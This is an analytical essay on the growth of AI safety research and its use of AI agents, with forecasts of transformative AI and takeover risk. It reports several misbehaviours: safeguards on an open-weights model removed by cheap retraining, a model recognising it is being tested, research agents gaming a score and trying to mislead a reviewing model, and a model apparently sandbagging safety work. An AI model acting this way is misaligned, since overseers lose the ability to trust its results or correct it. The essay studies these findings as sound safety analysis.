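The comparison with conservation biology depends on definitions as well as dates. Michael Soulé and Bruce Wilcox published a collection of papers on conservation biology in 1980, two years after the San Diego conference. Roman Yampolskiy's collection *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* came out in 2018, two years after *Concrete Problems*. If edited collections counted as textbooks, the two fields would have taken equally long to produce one. If AI safety includes fairness, the field had its own conferences by 2018 and a journal, *AI and Ethics*, by 2021. But fairness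 research began well before 2016, so this broader field would need an earlier starting date.

All three earlier fields succeeded, and there would probably be fewer dates to find for a field that failed. The comparison can therefore show that AI safety's pace is ordinary for a successful field, but not that AI safety will succeed.

### What AI safety could borrow

AI safety's journal may have come late partly because researchers could manage without one. Machine learning already had three large annual conferences that accepted safety papers, and it supplied many other things that a young field normally has to build or wait for.

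Trained researchers probably saved the most time. In the epidemic model of earlier fields, newcomers typically spent 1.4 to 5 years learning a subject before they published on it. The share of a group of learners who start publishing within t years is

share = 1 − e^(−t ÷ average apprenticeship)

If the average apprenticeship lasted four years, 22% of people would start publishing within the first year, compared with 86% if it lasted six months. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning already knows how to train a model and run an experiment, and may need only months to learn a safety problem, much as fullerene chemists needed little retraining to study carbon nanotubes. The six-month figure is an illustration, but a much shorter apprenticeship would make the number of authors rise much sooner.

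Machine learning conferences supplied AI safety with reviewers who would be expensive to replace. The main conferences accept 20–30% of submissions, so the 999 safety papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026 probably came from about 3,300 to 5,000 submissions. The founders of the Alignment Journal think it reasonable to pay reviewers about $3,000 in total for each paper. Reviewing all those submissions would have cost $10–15 million at that rate, or $3–4 million at the $850 a paper they budgeted for a conference in 2025. Machine learning conferences pay their reviewers nothing, and many reviewers have submitted papers to the same conference. Their reviews may be worth less than paid ones, but AI safety researchers didn't have to recruit the reviewers themselves.

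Software lets researchers test ideas sooner. Programs for building and training neural networks, such as PyTorch, automatically calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the error. The same calculation works for a small change in any pixel, which is what an attacker of an image classifier needs to know. Researchers on adversarial robustness could therefore use existing tools for ordinary training.

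Models with published weights let researchers skip training and develop shared methods faster. Two groups studying GPT-2 small have identical copies of it, so they don't have to account for differences between specimens, as biologists studying mice do. Interpretability has probably gained the most from published weights, because its researchers need access to a model's internal numbers, which companies rarely give to customers.

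Published weights also reduce the need for computing power. The Center for AI Safety has given safety researchers free use of 256 Nvidia A100 chips. Meta used about 3.3 million hours on chips of the same type to train its Llama 2 models, which would have kept the whole cluster busy for about 18 months. But the center's *Compute Cluster* describes a project in which researchers, starting from the published weights, spent a few hundred dollars retraining Llama 2 to refuse less than 1% of harmful requests, which showed how fragile its safeguards were.

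Salaries remove another delay, because AI companies could hire safety researchers as soon as they wanted them, while many bioethicists couldn't work full-time until there were new institutes and university posts. In the 2025 headcount, about 70 of the 600 technical staff worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Joining the field is also less risky for someone who can return to an ordinary machine learning job. However, other teams compete for the same people, which can work against safety.

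Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed. AI safety's supporters built its courses and most of its fellowships themselves, and safety groups wrote specialised software such as TransformerLens and Inspect. But even these were easier to build for people who could already program and had models to practise on.

### Diffusion models as a control

If help from machine learning explains much of AI safety's speed, other topics with the same help should have grown just as fast. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are a useful comparison because researchers working on them had the same conferences, software and supply of trained people, but philanthropists made no comparable effort to build the field.

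Khanbayov and Kurban found almost no papers on diffusion models at five conferences before 2021, about 128 in 2022 and about 2,101 in 2025. The table compares that rise with the rise in AI safety papers at three conferences.

| Topic | Papers in 2022 | Papers in 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models, five conferences | 128 | 2,101 | 16.4-fold |
| AI safety, three conferences | 48 | 744 | 15.5-fold |
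| Language models, five conferences | Under 340 | 3,720 | At least 11-fold |
| All papers, five conferences | 8,733 | 19,800 | 2.3-fold |

Paper counts for AI safety and diffusion models grew by almost the same factor over the same three years. Mechanistic interpretability grew about eightfold between 2023 and 2025, to 100 papers, while diffusion models grew 13-fold in the two years after 2022, from a much larger base. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the figure for diffusion models combines several related labels and the one for mechanistic interpretability may miss papers that use other terms. But these differences in labelling can't explain much of the gap between 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability and 2,101 on diffusion models.

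Smaller surges are common. Khanbayov and Kurban followed 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022, and 30 of them (13.5%), including interpretability as a whole, at least tripled in one of the next three years. Tripling was easier because all of machine learning was growing, and a topic that only kept its share would have grown 2.3-fold by 2025. Reinforcement learning grew steadily, with its papers increasing 8.7-fold between 2017 and 2025, barely more than the 8.1-fold increase in papers of all kinds.

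A surge in papers may not last, either. Papers on neural radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs, peaked at 31 at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, then declined as researchers took up a newer method.

Diffusion models are an imperfect control because they quickly became commercial products. The paper that set off their growth appeared in 2020, and OpenAI was using diffusion in its image generator DALL-E 2 by April 2022, a lag of about two years and less than half of RLHF's. AI safety may therefore have done well to grow as fast as diffusion did, although ChatGPT also created demand for safety research. Even so, the comparison leaves little reason to treat rapid growth in papers as a sign of unusual maturity.

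### Most authors come from outside

Most of the growth in safety papers at the three main conferences between 2019 and 2026 came from papers with no verified link to a known safety organisation, program or funder. They account for about 800 of the 945 papers added. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified link, compared with 150 of the 954 with available text (16%) in 2026.

The 16% is a lower limit, because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and looked only at the first page and the start of the acknowledgements. It may have missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the number of linked papers to about 167, still less than a fifth of the total. The field's institutions may also have influenced papers with no recorded link, since an author may have taken a safety course or used a safety group's software without mentioning it.

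AI safety may be becoming self-sustaining in Snodin's sense, since it no longer relies on one small group of people or funders. The linked papers still clearly depend on a single donor. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 of them from 2019 to 2026, and the next philanthropic funder in only 10. But most of the papers in the 2026 count would probably still get written without that money.

Another interpretation is that researchers are doing what they would have done anyway and describing it as safety. Someone who has always worked on training methods, for example, can now call the result alignment. Such work can still be useful, but if most of the growth came this way, the paper count would overstate how much extra effort is going into the most serious risks. The data cannot distinguish between the two interpretations, because the classification reflects a paper's topic, not the reason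 it was written.

### The price of borrowed institutions

The most direct drawback is dependence on companies. Outsiders can study published models in detail, but the most capable models usually belong to companies that decide who may test them and what testers may reveal, as METR found when Anthropic redacted its evidence. Free computing helps only some of those who need it. The Center for AI Safety now accepts new outside users for its cluster only if they have AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a meeting of nearly 200 people, lists as one of the field's weaknesses evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power used in deployment. Such evaluations may miss what a model can do with more time to think.

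Company researchers have better access, but their employers can reassign them, as OpenAI's repeated reorganisations showed. They also influence work outside their companies. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers in the conference data, but its staff appear as authors on 107, partly because they mentor and collaborate with outsiders. This spreads expertise quickly. It may also spread a company's view of which problems matter, though the counts do not measure this.

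The founders of the Alignment Journal argue that machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capabilities over long-term understanding, and that their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. Workshops are more open to unusual work but filter it badly and seldom give authors a formal publication. Online forums are fast, but only the most popular posts get close expert attention. The founders have an interest in this argument because they are launching an alternative.

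The conference data partly support them. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers are about AI control, and 5 are about "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. Interpretability and alignment training, which produce experiments and scores that reviewers are used to judging, have more than 1,100 between them. Small topics may have few papers because they are new or have few researchers. But conferences can also miss a lot of work, as they do in dangerous-capability evaluation.

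All four papers on the journal's list are theoretical or conceptual. One is about when a panel of possibly misaligned AI reviewers can safely approve another system's actions, and another reviews the limits of proposed ways to control superintelligent AI. The papers suggest that some researchers want a venue that doesn't require a benchmark result, though four papers are a tiny sample and the journal's stated interest in scientific foundations would attract such work anyway.

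Separate institutions also have drawbacks. In the autumn of 2026, two of the journal's four papers had no reviewers yet, even though the journal pays reviewers, while the large conferences can assign them automatically. The journal also plans to refuse work that has appeared at a conference or in another journal. A young researcher with a strong paper will therefore have to choose between specialist reviewers and a conference that employers in machine learning already recognise.

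## AI assistance in safety research since 2024

Machine learning has also given safety researchers AI systems that can do some of the research. In 2016 the number of people in a subfield was a fair guide to how much work it could do. If one researcher with AI agents can now do the work of several, a subfield could mature quickly without adding researchers. How much AI agents have increased researchers' output depends on the kind of work.

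### Four kinds of help

AI help with coding has changed most visibly. According to Arditi and colleagues, researchers in 2023 and 2024 could use chat assistants to discuss ideas or edit a draft, but not for much else. Coding agents can now write and run experiments. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which agents, with enough direction, did much of the technical work on a PhD-level project.

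In automated testing and auditing, AI systems examine another model's behaviour. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, for example, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test conversation, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. In 43% of conversations, the judge found that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. Automation made it practical to score every conversation, but people still have to interpret the scores.

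Automated interpretation uses one model to describe another's internal states in words. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an August 2026 test of "activation oracles", models trained to do this. Researchers built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and one on military submarines. Each oracle was good at spotting the other fixation but often missed its own. An oracle built from a model with a hidden flaw may therefore miss the same flaw in the model it examines.

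The most ambitious assistance comes from agents that propose and run whole research projects. Anthropic gave nine agents the weak-to-strong problem, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, they recovered 97% of the performance gap after 800 hours of combined work, or about five months of full-time work for one person, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that such agents are appealing because the team has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them.

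### Ten failures with a score

A larger test followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train bad behaviour out of small open models. They chose ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, the process was:

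1. Four agents survey the published methods and write a shared summary.
2. Five other agents each propose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or imitates a stronger model.
4. Each agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores the result.
5. The agents post their results to a shared forum and leaderboard, then try again, for up to 48 hours.

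The score comes from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each one, the program calculates how much of the gap to a perfect result the method has closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

It then takes the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 47% but a geometric mean of 33%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. A method also fails if it clearly harms the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

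Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents improved models on all ten alignment failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Training against a single benchmark did not carry over in this way, so the variety of tests mattered.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen's team paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips.

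The contest favoured the agents. They could test a method, see its score and improve it, while the researchers submitted their ideas without testing them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. If chance alone gave the scores a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would score about five points above its true level. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

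On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but this widely visible comparison makes the agents' lead look even larger because the 20% is the average of the human proposals. Anthropic says the best agent method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that the best human idea closed roughly 60–70% of the gap.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen's team compared 30 new runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. However, agents in both groups could read the same published literature, so they were still relying on human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one technique that people had already published.

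### Would the methods work on a commercial model?

The small models had about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen's team also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap on Petri, an open-source tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

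That is close, but Sonnet 5 was working directly towards a high Petri score, while a company's full training has to prepare a model for much else. The team did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also had no target for failures too new or rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which would allow far fewer attempts than a 30-minute experiment does.

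A monitor found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that future ones might.

### Choosing between proposals

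Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published the same month, tested whether models could pick which of two safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing them in pairs. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

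Researchers from outside that discussion agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance. The lowest-scoring model agreed about 41% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

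Some of the failures had simple causes. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions. If its overall score of 60% came from the same set-up, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Better instructions or training could probably fix this, so the 60% may understate the model's knowledge of research.

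The human figure is also open to challenge. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Commenters on *TASTE* pointed out that the models had no discussion, and that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. One of the benchmark's creators accepted it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Agreement is also weak evidence of being right, since ten researchers from similar programs could share the same mistaken preferences. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to useful results.

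### Why the two results differ

The agents in Chen's study got a score after every attempt, while the models in TASTE had no score to work towards. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) supports this explanation. It gives a model a fixed research problem and lets it design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent runs. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score. However, the eight tasks represent AI research in general, and the model did not have to decide whether any of them was worth doing.

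The pattern is similar for ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

AI helps most where a computer can score success. Adversarial robustness benefits most clearly, because software can test a defence against thousands of attacks. The benefit is smaller for work on chatbots, where it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful. Researchers who evaluate dangerous capabilities can run and mark many cybersecurity tasks automatically, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

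AI assistance helps scalable oversight research when researchers already know the answers, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, but the field is meant for tasks where nobody can supply them. Interpretability researchers can automate finding circuits and labelling neurons, but they still have no agreed test of whether an explanation of a large model is right. In agent foundations, a computer can check a proof, but someone has to decide which theorem would matter for safety.

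Automation could still help the harder subfields indirectly. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using automated researchers to test and improve evaluation methods, including scalable oversight and ways of detecting deceptive models. Better methods would make it safer to trust AI with work that is hard to check.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong safety case even if no AI system sabotages it. Human research contains undetected errors too, but agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same ones. A hundred copies of an agent are therefore not equivalent to a hundred researchers, however much work they finish. For example, if three independent reviewers each miss an error 10% of the time, all three will miss it in one case in a thousand,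 but three copies of a model with the same 10% miss rate will all miss it in one case in ten if they always miss the same errors.

According to two AI-written summaries of an OpenAI report in SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforms on tasks presented as safety research. If the summaries are accurate, speed on ordinary research tasks is a poor guide to speed on safety research.

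### How much faster can a project go?

Faster experiments speed up a whole project only as far as its slower parts allow. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 60 days of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 6 days and the other 40 days are unchanged, so the project takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. The table shows how the overall speedup depends on the share of work that AI can speed up.

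| Share of work that AI speeds up | That part goes 10 times faster | That part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times faster overall | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

In the 100-day example, the work that AI does not speed up rises from 40% of the project's time to 87%. If that work consists of choosing problems and judging results, better coding agents will add little, and better judgement will matter much more. Extending AI help from 60% of the work to 90% would more than double the speed again.

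If every project went 2.2 times faster, the 600 technical staff in the 2025 headcount could do as much work as about 1,300 people without AI. At the recent growth rate of 26% a year, the field would take more than three years to reach that size. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured what share of safety research AI can speed up. But even a moderate speed-up would be large compared with the growth in staff, and headcount would no longer track output as it used to.

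The formula leaves out the work that AI creates. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research runs at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred code changes, documented in dense jargon. People who read the logs often formed wrong or biased impressions. If checking such material added ten days, the 100-day project would take 56 days with AI instead of 46, and the speed-up would fall to 1.8. On the other hand, the formula also ignores any gain in quality from trying 150 methods where a person would have tried three.

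### Inflated paper counts

AI has also changed what a paper count measures. Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before or instead of publishing them elsewhere. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports the number of submissions from all sciences in three Septembers:

| Month | Submissions | Growth a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
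| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

Submissions took almost eight years to double the first time and two years the second time. At the earlier growth rate, there would have been about 24,700 in September 2026, roughly 15,600 fewer than there were. AI tools probably account for much of the difference, since the number of scientists cannot have doubled in two years. These figures compare single months, which are a rough basis for a trend.

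From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, and telescoper (2026) expects large teams to get around it by taking turns submitting. Counts of arXiv papers before and after that date are therefore not strictly comparable, and the limit may affect researchers who work alone more than those in large groups.

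Growth is even faster in arXiv's AI category, where submissions rose more than sixfold in two years (Avasthi, 2026). A safety topic whose papers doubled every year would have grown only fourfold and lost share in that category. Avasthi opposes the limit and argues that someone who uses AI to get from a question to a result in days is still doing science. Some of the extra papers surely contain real findings. But a sixfold rise in papers is no longer evidence of a similar rise in human effort, and it may not reflect a similar rise in knowledge.

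Conference counts are less affected by AI-generated papers because papers have to pass review, but reviewers use AI too. At the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, half of all reviews contained at least one passage that a detector flagged as AI-generated, compared with almost none in 2024. Arditi and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews scored 24 heavily AI-generated papers 1.38 points higher on average than human reviews of the same papers did. The sample is small, and the detector judges only writing style. Human reviewers still seem to have kept some control over quality, since over 90% of the papers chosen as highlights were mostly or entirely human-written.

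Safety's share of accepted papers is a more reliable measure of growth than the number of safety papers, because AI inflates both that number and the total. The share roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026, so AI tools probably do not explain all of safety's growth. A yearly count of distinct authors would also be harder to inflate, since someone who submits six papers counts once, but it would include newcomers who could not have produced a paper without AI. Single-author submissions to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* rose 13-fold in a year, and the journal now limits sole authors to two papers a year unless they also review or edit for it.

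## Growth rates set against forecasts of transformative AI

If AI safety keeps growing at its recent rate, it will have about twice as many technical researchers in 2028 as in 2025. Some forecasters expect AI systems to replace human AI researchers before then, while others think comparable changes are decades away.

### Projecting the headcount

A projection at a constant growth rate uses the formula

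N(t) = N₀ × (1 + g)^t

N₀ is the starting headcount, g is the yearly growth rate and t is the number of years. With 600 technical full-time equivalents in 2025 and growth of 26% a year, the figure for 2028 is 600 × 1.26³, or about 1,200. The table varies the starting count and the growth rate, and the last two rows add fellows who stay in the field.

| Assumption | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 people in 2025, growing 21% a year | 1,060 | 1,560 |
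| 600 people, growing 26% a year | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| 600 people, growing 40% a year | 1,650 | 3,230 |
| 1,200 people in 2025, growing 26% a year | 2,400 | 3,810 |
| 1,000 of the 2026 fellows join the 600, then 26% a year | 2,540 | 4,030 |
| 1,000 fellows join every year from 2026, with no other growth | 3,600 | 5,600 |

The 1,200 in the fourth row is the highest correction anyone suggested for people the 2025 count missed. The fellowship rows are optimistic because they assume that nobody leaves. Adding 1,000 newcomers to a staff of 600 would also give each existing researcher nearly two people to train, when senior researchers are already scarce.

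Newcomers also need time to learn. In earlier fields, the average apprenticeship lasted 1.4 to 5 years. At those rates, between 33% and 76% of people who entered at the end of 2026 would have started publishing by the end of 2028. In the second row, only the 600 people already there in 2025 would be fully trained in 2030 if everyone needed exactly five years, compared with about 1,380 of the 1,900 if everyone needed 1.4 years. People who already know machine learning may learn faster still.

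AI companies are growing too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 some four years later, or 78% a year. Many of those employees don't do research, but safety staff are probably still becoming a smaller share of the people working on advanced AI.

### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" for different events, so their dates are hard to compare. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) criticizes the *State of AI Report*, an annual review, for predicting "AGI 2027" in October without defining AGI. Lee contrasts the report with LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), which defined the term.

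The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast based on several models in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) responded with a slightly more cautious forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and debate, gave estimates in a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) and on a podcast summarised in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The table also includes a February 2026 survey of 59 people at a summit for leaders in work on existential risk.

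| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median year 2050 |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | Machines could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2033 (median answer) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
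| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" within a year, unless the industry slows |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI systems take control and people cannot stop them | About 10% within a year; about even odds within three years at full speed |

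Differences in definition don't explain the gap between the two surveys. LEAP's event leaves out physical work, which several summit respondents said had pushed their own dates later, yet LEAP's median is 17 years after the summit's. Who was surveyed probably matters more. A summit on existential risk attracts people who already expect powerful AI soon, while LEAP includes superforecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. That record is a reason to expect the event before 2050, though 18 months is a short period for testing forecasts that span decades.

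Lifland's team used several methods to forecast when the automated researcher would arrive, and the median dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. But *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

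The team's forecasts have also been unstable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed. At that time, the member with the earliest forecast gave the automated researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all of them thought it was likely to arrive in 2027, mainly because of one report by the evaluator METR. Christiano cited the same report, so these forecasts are not independent evidence of an early date.

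### What METR found and could not publish

METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index that combines many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building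 AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic said the evidence it redacted could help other developers. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) and the analysis of possible bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders therefore cannot check the two findings that matter most for predicting what comes next. If AI is causing the acceleration, better AI could increase it further, and a bottleneck could stop it. Publishing everything might not settle the question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

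Anthropic's public statements had suggested a slower pace. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

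Cotra, who did not work on METR's report, argues that a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation holds only if a short trend on well-specified tasks continues and carries over to work that is harder to score. METR's estimate is evidence that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence for any particular date.

### The case that the field is far too slow

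Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". If he is right, ordinary growth in AI safety cannot help much. At 26% a year, the field would have about 1,500 technical staff in 2029, and many of them would still be learning. RLHF took nearly five years to go from its first paper to a product. If a method first published today took as long, it would reach a product in 2031.

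Some of the problem would remain even with more staff. In another of the lectures, Christiano argued that models are already adjusting their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Weak security also makes it harder to gain time, because if a developer slowed down for safety, someone could steal its methods and race ahead. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which could take 6 to 12 months.

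According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), the warning carries more weight because Christiano used to expect AI to advance relatively gradually and people to make it safe. Christiano's view changed because of METR's report and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

Even so, the probabilities are one person's judgement, and they depend on what companies and governments do. A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to 27% over three years. A 50% risk over the same period would imply that the annual risk rises, that developers race ahead without precautions, or both. Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year. That leaves some time for safety research to help, though more for work already under way than for new recruits.

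### The case that institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years, so the next task would be to make trials faster without making them less safe. Their position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

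On this view, AI safety researchers may have more time than the shortest forecasts suggest, and society's protection does not depend on 600 specialists. Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as one of several defences and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected. A headcount of AI safety researchers leaves out most of the people who would strengthen hospitals, courts or computer networks against misuse of AI.

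Evidence about AI's ability to do research also supports this position. METR tested AI on well-specified tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. If AI cannot do open-ended research, it will be harder for automated research to keep accelerating.

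However, slow institutions protect people mainly from harms that depend on wide adoption. A company can use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators to change, and an AI system that escaped its developer's control could cause harm without anyone's permission. The agents' failures are better evidence against an early takeover, but they are failures of current models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests on newer models, and their case would be considerably weaker if those models succeeded.

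### The case that a small field can be enough

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Cotra estimates the speed-up at Anthropic in three steps:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress.
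2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With the same computing power, researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the necessary speed-up to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, although Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too high. One person working ten times as fast also usually gets more done than ten people. If AI made 600 safety researchers ten times as fast, they could therefore do more than 6,000 people working without it, a number that no row in the projection table reaches by 2030.

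The same AI would also bring the deadline closer. Suppose capabilities advance twice as fast, while safety research follows the square-root rule in Cotra's second step and its computing power stays fixed. Safety research would then need a fourfold speed-up in labour to keep pace. A tenfold speed-up would make its progress √10, or 3.2, times as fast, so it would gain on capabilities. With a speed-up of 2.2 times, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast, and safety research would fall further behind. These figures ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the true requirement could be higher.

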